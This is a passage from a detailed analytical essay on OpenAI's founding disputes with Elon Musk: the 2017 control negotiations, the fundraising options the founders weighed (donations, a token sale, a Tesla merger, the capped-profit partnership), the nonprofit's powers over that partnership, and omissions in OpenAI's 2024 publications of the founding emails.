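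They wrote to Musk that they badly wanted to work with him, and offered to make themselves "easily firable" if that would help. They objected to the structure, which gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he did not want to control the finished AGI, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he disliked, and this showed them how important control was to him. They expected him to keep control as the company made progress, "despite current intent to the contrary".

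Musk had apparently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because the company would matter far more than any individual once it was close to AGI. They could have added that a non-solicit agreement would have made leaving less of a threat by barring them from recruiting their colleagues afterwards.

Brockman and Sutskever then applied one of Musk's own arguments to him. Musk had helped found OpenAI partly because he feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, and concluded that it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

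They were objecting to what the structure would allow, so their argument did not require them to think badly of Musk. The board rules support them, since every step that would have reduced his power needed his consent. The letter is weaker on the alternative, because they wrote that "some other structure" could avoid the danger but did not describe one. They also did not repeat a more useful proposal from Zilis's memo, the limit of two or three years.

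Their doubts about Altman were more personal. They praised his judgment on structure and said that when they were stuck, he had always had an answer that "turned out to be deep and correct". But they had not been able to trust him fully because they did not understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a system learns to minimise, by which they meant what he was trying to achieve. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it connected with his political goals.

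Brockman and Sutskever feared what Musk might do with control and were unsure why Altman wanted it. They also thought the two men together had made the nonprofit work, because Altman acted as a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk. They considered themselves much worse at counterbalancing him.

They also criticized themselves for letting the prospect of money influence them and for being "careless" about what one person's control would mean for the world. They had not thought seriously about success because planning for it seemed hubristic. They admitted, "We did not speak our full truth during the negotiation." They asked all four to meet that same day, and hoped to go on and create the company.

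Brockman and Sutskever wrote in the letter that they had not raised their concerns with Musk or Altman, but this overstates how little Musk had heard. More than three weeks earlier, Zilis had told him that their non-negotiable condition was that no one person have absolute control of AGI. They may have meant that they had never told him directly, or they may have dropped the point in the meantime.

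### The replies

Musk answered at 2:17, nine minutes after the letter arrived. "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw," he wrote. He said they could "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for them to create a start-up. He added, "Discussions are over."

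Musk soon added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, because "that is no longer on the table." Altman replied to everyone the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In that email, he did not answer the questions about his motives.

Zilis spoke to Altman on September 22 and told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever. He found their messaging inconsistent and "childish at times", and disliked how much they had told the staff. He planned to step away for ten days and decide how much he wanted to work with them. Brockman and Sutskever knew they would have to guarantee that they would not leave and start something else.

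### Two explanations of the breakdown

OpenAI's explanation, as its lawyer Savitt told the jury, is that its founders "refused to turn the keys of artificial intelligence over to one person." The letter and Musk's own board email are good evidence for this. Sutskever also testified that Musk did not object to a for-profit but insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests, according to The Mendocino Voice.

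Saying that Brockman and Sutskever "refused" leaves out how close they came to agreeing. They proposed a cap table that gave Musk a majority, and they were considering their final commitment the day before the letter. Even then they asked for a meeting rather than rejecting him, and he ended the talks. OpenAI's December 2024 heading "We rejected Elon's terms" fits the outcome better than the thread, in which they objected to the terms and he withdrew them.

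OpenAI's account also does little to explain Altman's part in the dispute. Brockman and Sutskever told him in writing that they could not fully trust his judgments, and asked why he wanted so badly to run the company. If they had only been resisting Musk's demands, they would have had no reason to raise these concerns with Altman in the same letter.

Musk explained that he did not want to pay for other people's start-up. Michigan Public (2026) reported that on the stand he called himself "a fool who created free funding for them to create a startup". He said that if the others wanted to get rich, they should do it through a for-profit, not through a nonprofit that he funded. He also testified that they had "gone back on what they had agreed on previously" and wanted as much of the company as they could get.

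Musk's complaint that Brockman and Sutskever changed their minds is fair, because they had negotiated for weeks and, by their own admission, had not been frank with him. His email of 20 September also makes sense. Without an agreement on a company, he risked paying the salaries of people who might soon leave and use what they had learned in their own business.

The explanation fits the rest of the negotiation much less well. Under the cap table, Musk would have owned more than half of the start-up, over four times as much as any of the others, so he would hardly have been funding it for their benefit. Brockman and Sutskever also offered in their letter to give up their equity, which suggests that shares were not their main concern. A large stake would have protected Musk from others profiting at his expense, so that worry does not explain why he also needed a majority of the board and the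 post of chief executive.

His later requests are even harder to explain this way. According to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk would consider them committed to the nonprofit if they promised not to quit for some time, signed a non-solicit agreement and gave him two more board seats. The first two conditions would have protected a donor who feared they would leave, but the extra seats would only have given him more control over a charity in which nobody could own shares. Brockman likewise testified that Musk would not resume his donations without conditions, even after he and Sutskever had accepted the nonprofit.

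They never agreed, and Musk never resumed the quarterly payments. He also did not apply the ban on recruiting to his own companies. That October he told Ben Rapoport, his co-founder at Neuralink, to hire independently "or directly from OpenAI" (exhibit 719). He testified that, as far as he knew, Neuralink had not hired anyone from OpenAI.

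## Four ways to raise the money, from donations to capped equity

After the talks collapsed in September 2017, OpenAI was still a charity, and Musk had stopped his quarterly payments. Over the next eighteen months, the founders considered donations, a digital token sale, a merger with Tesla, and investment with a cap on profits. These plans overlapped. As late as 11 February 2018, Zilis told Musk that OpenAI's leaders had not decided between donations, an equity fundraise and a private token sale, according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*.

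### Donations

Zilis summarised for Musk a conversation of 22 September 2017 in which Altman was confident of raising only tens of millions of dollars in donations. Brockman and Sutskever hoped for hundreds of millions. Altman thought Karnofsky might give $100 million, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed to anything.

A gift of that size never came. Donors other than Musk gave about $95 million in total from 2016 to 2020, so none of them can have given $100 million. The published emails do not explain why the gift never came. Altman may have been too hopeful, or Karnofsky may have lost interest when OpenAI resumed planning a for-profit, since the larger gift depended on OpenAI remaining a charity.

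The fundraising drive began in early November, when Brockman and Sutskever showed Musk their ideas for increasing donations. Musk thought a $10 billion target would scare donors away, but he encouraged the two men to try. According to Brockman's notes, which OpenAI published in 2026, Musk would let them give donors "any fancy title" and would accept a lesser title himself. Brockman left pleased. He wrote that he and Sutskever now had a goal, and that success would show they could outperform Musk "even at something he's great at".

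Donors would have received no shares, but they could still have gained influence through a seat on the charity's board, like Karnofsky's. In January 2018 Brockman suggested six new directors to Musk, all of them people he had been talking to about money. Musk also wanted new directors and called the existing board "very weak".

The founders kept thinking about a company during the fundraising drive. PC Gamer reports that they raised the B-corp idea with Musk again in December, though much less forcefully than Brockman had written about it in his private notes.

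In a 31 January email, which OpenAI published in December 2024, Brockman told Musk about the fundraising conversations. He said that he and Sutskever could persuade "reputable people" that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people were much keener to invest than to donate. He gave no amounts, so the email does not show how much investment or donations could have raised.

In the same email, Brockman wrote that OpenAI's "biggest tool" was the moral high ground, and that to keep it they should try their "best to remain a non-profit". He argued that AI was going to shake up society, so their duty should be to humanity. He also wanted more work on safety and wrote that OpenAI would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". But he also told Musk that Altman was working on a new fundraising structure and that they would like Musk's feedback on it.

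OpenAI raised about half of its $100 million goal in donations in 2018, so Altman's forecast of tens of millions was right. It received only about $36 million in contributions in 2019 and 2020 combined, but by then it was offering supporters the chance to invest.

### The coin offering

By mid-January 2018 the founders were discussing a much larger fundraising option, an initial coin offering (ICO). According to *Elon Musk likes Bitcoin* (Kubinec, 2026), ICOs attracted a great deal of speculative money in the late 2010s, and many of the projects collapsed soon after collecting it.

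OpenAI says the plan was to raise $10 billion, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. That amount was more than 200 times the donations the charity had received by the end of 2017.

In their published emails, the founders never explain what a buyer would have got for the money. The best clue is an email Zilis sent Musk that March, describing the ICO as a kind of "instrument to purchase compute in advance". On that description, a token would have worked like a voucher for future computing time rather than a share in OpenAI.

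Selling tokens redeemable for computing power could have avoided the dispute over control that ended the September talks, because token buyers do not normally elect directors. The nonprofit's board could have raised billions and kept control. However, OpenAI was short of computing power and would have owed some of it to token holders.

On 21 January, Altman told Musk that members of OpenAI's safety team had "a lot of concerns" about the offering and its "possible unintended effects in the future". He did not specify the concerns, but one obvious risk was that OpenAI would have had little control over who ended up holding the tokens, and therefore over who had a claim on powerful computers. Altman planned to consult the whole staff in confidence the next day because he wanted their agreement early, and Musk replied, "Absolutely."

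OpenAI says Musk had already backed the offering by then. In its account, he congratulated the others in mid-January on a successful fundraise, agreed to a $10 billion ICO and told them they had solved the long-term funding problem. OpenAI published no email or notes to support this. Musk's "Absolutely" is weak evidence for it, since he may have been agreeing only to the staff consultation. Zilis's email of 11 February is slightly stronger evidence. She reminded him of the token offering "you guys had discussed before", so he had at least taken part in the discussions.

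On 31 January Musk wrote that he had considered the ICO and would not support it. He expected it to cause "a massive loss of credibility" for OpenAI and everyone involved, and called it "an unwise diversion". In refusing, he did not object to a for-profit subsidiary. If OpenAI's description of the plan is accurate, he rejected a for-profit scheme because it would look disreputable.

Brockman answered that the decision matched "the evolution of our own thinking", so Musk was probably not the only one with doubts. Private token sales remained an option for at least another eleven days. By 25 March Altman had dropped the idea, and in April he told Zilis that OpenAI was definitely not doing an ICO.

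Kubinec reports that when lawyers raised the plan at trial, Musk said of cryptocurrencies, "Some of them have merit, but most of them are scams." He said this in 2026, after a boom and several busts, so it is poor evidence of what he thought in January 2018.

### Tesla

According to OpenAI, Musk began arguing in the autumn of 2017 that it should become part of Tesla. As part of Tesla, OpenAI would immediately have a billion-dollar budget, about 35 times what it spent that year, and the budget would grow exponentially. The billion-dollar figure comes from OpenAI's account and does not appear in the emails it published.

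Karpathy made the most detailed case for the merger. On 31 January 2018, after Musk asked him what made sense, he wrote that OpenAI was "burning cash" and that its funding model could never reach the scale needed to compete with Google. He added that if OpenAI couldn't compete, publishing its research might even do harm, because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a far larger scale.

Karpathy then considered turning OpenAI into an independent company. He expected it to attract a lot of investment with its current team, and perhaps to earn steadier revenue over time. But he thought building a product from scratch would take a long time and distract the researchers, and that the investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions".

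Karpathy preferred that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". He compared the plan to a two-stage rocket. Tesla had already built the first stage, the Model 3 with its supply chain, onboard computer and internet connection. The second stage would be a self-driving car, which OpenAI could help develop by training large neural networks. He thought this might work in two or three years. Tesla could then sell many more cars and trucks, raise its market value to a figure that seems to mean several hundred billion dollars, and fund AI research from the revenue. He had ruled out Apple and Amazon as partners because their "company DNA" was incompatible.

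Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever four hours later. He wrote that Karpathy was "exactly right" and that only Tesla "could even hope to hold a candle to Google". Even with Tesla, he thought the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers attributes the "cash cow" proposal to Musk and places it among the 2017 discussions, but Karpathy wrote those words in 2018.

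Karpathy's objections to an independent company also apply to Tesla. A self-driving car is a product, and working on one would have distracted OpenAI's researchers just as much. Tesla also had investors, and Karpathy may have thought they would interfere less because Musk ran the company, but he did not explain this, and he was recommending his own employer.

Tesla was also a less certain source of money than a "cash cow" would be. In November 2017, Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever that he could raise a billion dollars for Tesla in a week, adding, "have you seen that company's financials?" He was boasting that he could raise money even though Tesla's accounts looked unattractive. The AI budget would therefore probably have depended at first on investors' confidence in Musk. But a year later he told Gabe Newell, the Valve co-founder and OpenAI donor, that Tesla had cash flow "on the order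 of billions of dollars per year" to spend on hardware.

The other founders had several objections. In September, writing about the purchase of a chipmaker, Brockman and Sutskever had pointed out that Tesla's duty to its shareholders conflicted with OpenAI's mission. The conflict would have been worse if Tesla had owned the whole laboratory. In Brockman's notes of a conversation on 6 November, Sutskever says he does not want Tesla to be their only strategy, or to be "locked into" it. Altman was willing for Musk to build AI at Tesla while the others carried on with OpenAI. He wanted Musk to stay on the board and hoped Tesla might build hardware OpenAI could use. In his journal, Brockman preferred even the nonprofit to Tesla.

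OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla either, according to OpenAI. If they had resigned, the merger would have lost almost all its value, since the charity owned little besides its research. A merger would also have given Musk, as Tesla's chief executive, the authority over OpenAI that the others had declined to give him in September, and they would not have received the shares and board seats they had negotiated for themselves.

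### Musk leaves

In his email of 31 January, Musk had named two possible ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, "perhaps both simultaneously". Expanding OpenAI would require stronger directors and a large increase in donations. He also complained about how the others had managed OpenAI. He said he would be much more involved if they fixed the problems, but would otherwise reduce his involvement to "near zero" and publicly reduce his association. Brockman replied that the best future would come from expanding OpenAI.

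In February, Musk told the other three on a video call that he was leaving the board. Zilis told him afterward that Sutskever had looked "visibly devastated", and asked whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to keep information flowing. Musk told her to, "but we are going to actively try to move three or four people" to Tesla. He expected more to follow without being asked (Field lists the texts as exhibit 761). He wrote that OpenAI had little chance of being "a serious force" if he concentrated on AI at Tesla.

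Musk said goodbye to the staff at a meeting on 20 February. OpenAI says he told them he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla because he believed no other organisation could get enough money. He also agreed to keep donating and advising, according to Gonzalez Rogers, but then paid only the rent.

On 25 March Zilis reminded Musk that he was "still technically on the board" and needed to send Altman one line resigning with effect from 20 February. OpenAI's motion gives 21 February as the effective date. By the time Zilis wrote, Altman had begun designing the structure that OpenAI would adopt, so Musk may still have been a director on paper when that work started.

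At trial, Altman said Musk's departure had raised morale among employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). But Musk's November 2018 email to Newell better explains why he left. He wrote that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI could muster the resources" to counterbalance Google and had decided to try through Tesla instead. He didn't mention any betrayal of the charity, though he was writing privately to another donor, years before he sued, and had no obvious reason to hide such a complaint.

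### How the capped profit developed

Zilis described the new plan to Musk on 25 March 2018. Altman was thinking about an instrument that would let four or five large companies invest, with their returns capped at 50 times what they put in. The companies would be paid only if OpenAI achieved "some semblance of money-making AGI". She said they seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons", presumably meaning early access to OpenAI's technology.

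The idea may go back to January, when Brockman mentioned that Altman was working on a structure that did not need a public offering. Brockman did not describe the structure, and in February OpenAI's leaders were still considering a private token sale as well.

In March, Microsoft heard about a related plan for a commercial venture selling AI training hardware. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. In an email that Gonzalez Rogers quotes in her order, he wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an effort to gather machine-learning talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was reacting to the hardware business, but his objection also applied to the capped company, because investors would buy a stake in a team and research that donations had paid for.

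On 23 April Zilis told Musk that Altman wanted to begin the first round of investment within four to six weeks. She expected the money to come mostly from Reid Hoffman, with perhaps some from companies. But Altman did not send Musk a term sheet, a summary of the proposed deal, until 31 August, and OpenAI did not announce the company until the following March.

The Verge's *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet?* describes the term sheet, trial exhibit 236, as about four pages long. It opened with a purple box warning investors that they might lose their entire investment and advising them to view it "in the spirit of a donation", partly because nobody could know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could put all the money it earned back into research. Investors therefore had no right to a payment even in a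 good year. The nonprofit's directors owed their legal duties only to the nonprofit.

Birchall, Musk's wealth manager, was unimpressed. Lopatto and Robertson reported from the trial that he told Zilis it was a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and that investors would be "very focused on ROI" (return on investment). He was right about their motive, since people giving money as a donation would not need a contract that could pay them back many times over. But the structure was not entirely plain vanilla, because ordinary investors do not accept a cap on their returns or directors who owe them no duty.

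OpenAI (2019) announced the partnership on 11 March in *OpenAI LP*. Returns for first-round investors were capped at 100 times their investment, double the figure from a year earlier. OpenAI justified the cap as "commensurate with the risks" and expected lower multiples in later rounds.

The higher cap made the offer attractive to people who were less sure that OpenAI would succeed. An investor who expects to receive either the maximum or nothing needs a 2% chance of success to break even on average at 50 times, but only a 1% chance at 100 times. No published email explains why OpenAI doubled the figure. Large companies may have accepted 50 times because they also wanted access to the technology, which was presumably worth less to the investors OpenAI actually found.

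Those investors included Hoffman's charitable foundation and Vinod Khosla's venture capital firm, Khosla Ventures. Lazarus (2026) reports that Khosla later described his investment as partly an ideological bet on democratising AI and partly a geopolitical hedge. OpenAI did not announce how much the first round raised.

Critics thought the cap was too high to matter. TechCrunch reported concerns that the structure was "limited" in name only. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020) compared a 100-fold return with the returns on unusually good early investments. Most start-ups would never reach such a limit.

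OpenAI did lower the multiple, as this table shows. The amounts for Microsoft come from Gonzalez Rogers's order, and the multiples follow from them.

| Date | Investor | Amount invested | Maximum return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018, proposed | Four or five large companies | Not stated | Not stated | 50 |
| March 2019, announced | First round, including Hoffman's foundation and Khosla Ventures | Not stated | Not stated | 100 |
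| July 2019 | Microsoft | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | Microsoft | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | Microsoft | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", which matches Microsoft's terms that year.

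An OpenAI representative testified that the partnership's total profit cap was still "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would receive the residual returns only after that amount was reached. In 2019 OpenAI expected, if successful, to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe to investors and staff. Two orders of magnitude above $250 billion is $25 trillion. The nonprofit's claim on the excess could therefore be worth a great deal if OpenAI built AGI and transformed the economy, but nothing if OpenAI became only a very successful technology company.

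### The nonprofit's powers over the partnership

In 2017 the founders planned a company in which the largest investor would appoint the most directors. OpenAI LP separated investment from control. The nonprofit ran the partnership as its general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. Fortune (2025) notes that the investors had no vote on management decisions.

Everyone who joined also signed an agreement that OpenAI's Charter came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their money. The Charter, a statement of principles OpenAI had drafted in the spring of 2018, included a promise to merge with a like-minded organisation if that would avoid an unsafe race to AGI. The 2019 announcement added that investors might get nothing from such a merger. Altman showed Zilis a draft of his October 2022 text to Musk, in which he wrote that the structure also let the board "cancel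 all equity if needed for safety". The phrase does not appear in the message Musk received, as Field quotes it. Together, these terms were OpenAI's answer to Karpathy's fear that investors would push it in the wrong direction.

Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake in the partnership at one time. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision about paying investors or employees.

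The board had eight members in March 2019: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Hoffman, Karnofsky, Zilis, Adam D'Angelo of Quora, and Tasha McCauley. At most three could have a stake. If Brockman and Sutskever each had one and Hoffman's foundation counted as his, the board was already at the limit. Altman had told Musk in August 2018 that he would probably take no equity because he liked being "completely unconflicted", and by March 2019 the limit may have given him a second reason.

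Each director on this board had one vote, so nobody had voting power close to the four of seven seats Musk had asked for. The arrangement largely addressed Brockman and Sutskever's objection to giving one person control of AGI. Musk said at trial that he did not object to a nonprofit having a capped for-profit arm, according to The Verge.

In return, the nonprofit moved all of its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company, Gonzalez Rogers found. It kept the right to govern the company but depended on it for nearly everything else. According to PC Gamer, when the board fired Altman in November 2023, he returned after Microsoft intervened and most of the directors left. The investors had no formal power to remove the directors, but Microsoft had a new subsidiary ready as a possible replacement for OpenAI.

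In the announcement, OpenAI had also reserved the right to update the structure "as the world changes", though it insisted that its commitment to the mission was legal and personal. In February 2022, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft that included removing the nonprofit from formal control. The stated reason was to reduce "private benefit risk", the danger that a charity would be found to serve private interests.

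Selling technology was another possible source of pressure. In March 2019 OpenAI said it was concentrating on research rather than commercial products. Four months later it agreed to make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling its pre-AGI technology. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology, and would refuse if a licence conflicted with the mission. OpenAI could therefore decline to sell a given model, but it still needed money to develop the next one.

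### Whether donations had failed

Altman emailed Musk a draft of the OpenAI LP announcement on 6 March 2019 (exhibit 239). The draft said OpenAI expected to need "many billions of dollars" and added, "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit." The version published five days later left out that sentence and said instead that OpenAI wanted to increase its ability to raise capital and knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance.

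Similarly, the draft said OpenAI had "needed to scale much faster" than planned, and the published version changed "needed" to "decided". The new wording matches the emails more closely, since they show that OpenAI could have continued as a smaller laboratory and that its leaders chose to compete with Google.

The deleted sentence was strictly true, because OpenAI had not raised billions in donations. But it could make readers think OpenAI had asked for billions and been refused. No published document records such an appeal. The known goal for 2018 was $100 million, and donors gave half of it.

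That was a failure by OpenAI's own standard, but the charity could still operate. Donations covered almost all of its spending in 2018. Donors were still willing to give in January, and they supported the laboratory throughout the year Altman was designing its replacement. OpenAI's low cash balance that December was a more serious problem, because it had to keep finding new gifts to stay the same size.

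The founders also gave the donation drive little time. About ten weeks passed between the meeting with Musk on 6 November and the discussion of a $10 billion coin offering, and they had brought up the B-corp with him again in December. Brockman had predicted that fundraising would be totally different once OpenAI succeeded with its robot hand and its five-player Dota team. In December 2018, Altman was still planning both the hand demonstrations and the final Dota tournament for the following year. OpenAI announced the partnership before the hand's best-known result, with a Rubik's Cube. So the founders never learned how much those successes would have raised if donations had been the only way to support OpenAI.

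Donations seem unlikely to have brought in $10 billion, which is 200 times what donors gave in 2018. Fortune's 2025 account says Microsoft and other backers were not willing to give billions as charity and wanted a financial return. Altman was already discussing a "multi-billion dollar investment" when he sent Musk the draft. Microsoft committed $1 billion in July 2019, more than seven times what OpenAI received in donations from 2016 to 2020.

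The emails therefore support the view that the founders judged donations to be too small, but offer less support for the view that donations were too slow. Altman had hoped to start within weeks, but equity took almost a year to arrange, and Brockman wrote in November 2017 that more money would not yet speed up the work.

Donations after March 2019 cannot settle the question, because supporters could by then invest in OpenAI instead. Hoffman's foundation had donated to the charity and then became one of the partnership's first investors. Investing supported the same research and offered a possible hundredfold return, so such supporters had much less reason to donate.

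## What OpenAI's 2024 publications left out

OpenAI published founding emails twice in 2024, on 5 March and 13 December. In March it wrote that it wanted to share what it had learned about its mission and "some facts about our relationship with Elon". In December it complained that Musk had reframed his claims four times in less than a year, and that he should be competing "in the marketplace rather than the courtroom". Both times OpenAI relied on Musk's own emails. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told The Verge (2024) in November that the emails "continue to speak for themselves". The strength of that argument depends on which emails OpenAI chose and where it cut them.

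In each post, OpenAI gave its own account with short quotations and printed source emails alongside it. It cut text from the quotations, and in several cases a careful reader could have found the missing words elsewhere in the same post.

| Post | What OpenAI quoted in its narrative | What it cut | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Musk's advice to announce $1 billion, and his promise to cover any shortfall | "This is real" | Makes the promise sound weaker, which does not help OpenAI |
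| March | "Tesla is the only path" | That this was Musk's and a colleague's opinion | Makes the judgment sound more certain |
| December | The structure "doesn't seem optimal" | Musk's reason, that Y Combinator stock plus a charity salary would confuse incentives | Turns a complaint about pay into one about nonprofits |
| December | Musk would "unequivocally have initial control" | "but this will change quickly" | Hides that he described his control as temporary |
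| December | "Discussions are over" | His suggestion that the others "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" | Hides the alternative he offered |

OpenAI marked the first three cuts with an ellipsis but not the last two. The cut about control matters most, because OpenAI placed the quotation under a heading in which it accused Musk of demanding "absolute control". OpenAI had a good case without the cut, since Musk's proposed board rules would have let him keep his majority for as long as he liked. Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails* repeated the shortened quotation.

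### Openness

In March OpenAI claimed that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". It quoted Sutskever's email of 2 January 2016, to which Musk had replied "Yup". Sutskever had written that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

OpenAI ended the quotation with an ellipsis, omitting Sutskever's qualification that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term", for the sake of recruitment. OpenAI did include those words in a footnote, and a GitHub user, sdan (2024), saved a copy of the footnotes the next day with the sentence intact. The copy stops before Musk's reply, but The Verge describes a trial exhibit (number 516) that contains both.

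The missing words are consistent with OpenAI's claim, which was about AGI rather than early research, but they limit what Musk agreed to in 2016. Sutskever did not say when the medium term would end. In his first lawsuit, Musk objected to the secrecy around GPT-4, which came seven years later, and argued that GPT-4 already amounted to AGI. If GPT-4 was AGI, OpenAI became secretive at about the point when Musk had agreed it should.

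OpenAI's narrative also left out Sutskever's reason for secrecy. He worried about a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in what AI can do. He thought that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easier for "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. The agreement Musk alleged in 2024 also allowed secrecy for safety reasons, so the full email fits his version of the deal as well as OpenAI's. It does not show that Musk would have accepted secrecy for commercial reasons.

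OpenAI left out other emails that could have supported its case. In March 2016 Brockman asked Musk to approve a statement for *Wired* saying that giving away research was best in the short term but might not be later, for example if a technology was dangerous. Musk replied, "Sounds good." That May, Brockman told him that Google's policy staff wanted to talk about closed-source AI (exhibit 532). Brockman planned to tell them that it was fine to make money from AI and that "we may even generate revenue ourselves one day". In The Verge's account of the exchange, Musk asked only who had called and did not object to the mention of revenue.

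### The nonprofit Musk proposed

The December timeline began with the heading "OpenAI started as a nonprofit, which Elon questioned". OpenAI printed Musk's email of 20 November 2015 suggesting "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" under this heading, and commented that "we felt a nonprofit was the right path at the time".

OpenAI did not publish the exchange in which Musk, probably two days later, proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3". Altman took part in the exchange, so OpenAI could have found it in his mailbox. It became exhibit 12 at trial.

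This omission changes the meaning. The heading is accurate, since Musk did question the structure, but the comment after it suggests that he wanted a company while the others insisted on a charity. He later proposed a stricter charity than Altman did.

### The billion dollars and the $20 million a year

In March 2024, OpenAI wrote that Musk had said it should announce a $1 billion commitment, and in the next sentence that it had received less than $45 million from him. Both statements are true, but together they suggest that he promised the full $1 billion and gave less than a twentieth of it.

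OpenAI left out a smaller agreement made in between. On 25 February 2016 Altman asked Musk, "Can you do $20MM a year" for the next three years, according to The Tech Emails Files, an online archive of documents from the case. Musk agreed. Altman was to give $10 million a year himself, and other donors $5 million (exhibit 71).

Under the later agreement, Musk was to give $60 million over three years. He gave $38 million, including rent that he paid until 2020, which was more than a third short. The agreement did not cancel his promise to cover whatever others failed to give, but it is better evidence of what the founders expected from him each year. It also included a promise by Altman, whose donations OpenAI did not list in the post. The other donors gave far more than the $5 million a year expected of them.

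### The missing autumn of 2017

In its March post, OpenAI wrote that it and Musk had decided on a for-profit "in late 2017". In its December post, it dated the decision to the summer of 2017, which fits the emails much better, because by late 2017 the talks had collapsed and the founders were planning to raise donations for the nonprofit.

OpenAI's December timeline has only four sentences on the months between the rejection of Musk's terms in September 2017 and his warning about Google in January 2018. In them, OpenAI wrote that Musk proposed moving it into Tesla, that the staff did not want to go, and that "we spent the next months trying to find another way to raise the capital".

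Two days after the break, Brockman and Sutskever had told Zilis that they wanted to continue with the nonprofit, and she passed this on to Musk. Altman said the same to her that afternoon and added that almost everyone on the staff now knew the for-profit was not happening. OpenAI may not have had its own copies of her emails to Musk, but Musk's lawyers had filed them a month before the December post, and Brockman, Sutskever and Altman knew what they had told her.

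This is the most important omission in either post. Musk's fraud claim depended on what the others told him while he was deciding whether to keep supporting the charity, and this was when they told him they would keep the nonprofit. Readers of the timeline could easily conclude that everyone had wanted a for-profit from the summer of 2017 on and that only Musk's demands delayed it. Engadget summarised it much that way, going from the dispute over control to Musk's departure in 2018 without mentioning the return to the nonprofit.

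The December post does contain some evidence of that return. OpenAI printed Musk's suggestion that the others continue as a nonprofit and Altman's reply that he remained enthusiastic about one, but did not say that they then acted on the suggestion. In January 2026, after the court had unsealed parts of Brockman's journal, OpenAI published more of its notes from that autumn.

OpenAI also left out evidence that would have helped it. In March it wrote that Musk had withheld funding during the talks and that Reid Hoffman "bridged the gap to cover salaries and operations". It published no document to support this, did not say how much Hoffman gave, and dropped the claim about Musk from the December post. The trial exhibits later confirmed that Musk had told Birchall to hold back the August payment.

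OpenAI also gave an incomplete account of the new company. It printed the registration and wrote that Musk had directed Birchall to create a public benefit corporation, but left out Musk's text message explaining that he was doing this "as I promised Greg and Ilya". Without the message, Musk appears to have set up the company on his own initiative.

### Tesla, the zero and the last word on the partnership

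OpenAI wrote in the December post's heading for January 2018 that Musk had predicted "certain failure unless we merged into Tesla". Musk did not mention a merger in the email under that heading, dated 31 January. He named a major expansion of OpenAI, funded by donations, as an option alongside Tesla.

The heading better fits Musk's email of the following morning, which endorsed Karpathy's proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla. OpenAI had published that email in March but did not reprint it in December, so it had evidence for roughly what the heading claims but printed the wrong email. The one-day difference matters a little because on 31 January Musk was still willing to consider a larger OpenAI funded by donations.

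In March OpenAI also wrote that Musk left "saying that our probability of success was 0". The email it published with the 0% figure dates from December 2018, ten months after he left the board, and in it Musk gave that figure only "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". He may have said something similar when he left. On 1 February 2018 he wrote that Tesla's chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small but "just isn't zero", which implies that he thought OpenAI's chance on its own was zero.

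Neither post included Altman's answer to the 0% email. According to The Verge's description of exhibit 853, he asked to meet Musk and discuss how to raise the percentage. He believed OpenAI had a good plan and path to the capital it needed, but was not executing quickly enough. Musk replied that OpenAI was "not a serious counterweight" and would only fall further behind. The exchange weakens the impression that Musk's warning taught OpenAI how much money it needed, because Altman was already working on the capped-profit partnership and the weakness he admitted to was slow execution.

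In its timeline, OpenAI wrote that it sent Musk an advance copy of the March 2019 announcement of OpenAI LP, and that his "only feedback" was a request to make clear he had no financial interest in the new entity. Altman did send him a draft on 6 March. But Musk made the request on 11 March, after the announcement, in response to a Bloomberg article that he forwarded.

The day before the announcement, Altman also texted Musk to check the wording about his past involvement, and Musk agreed to talk by phone (exhibit 863). If they spoke, Musk may have given other feedback on that call. OpenAI is still right about the broader point that he did not object in writing to the new company when he learned of it.

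### What the black bars covered

OpenAI did not explain its redactions in either post. It had obvious reasons to remove email addresses and the names of possible donors, but it also removed some information that readers needed.

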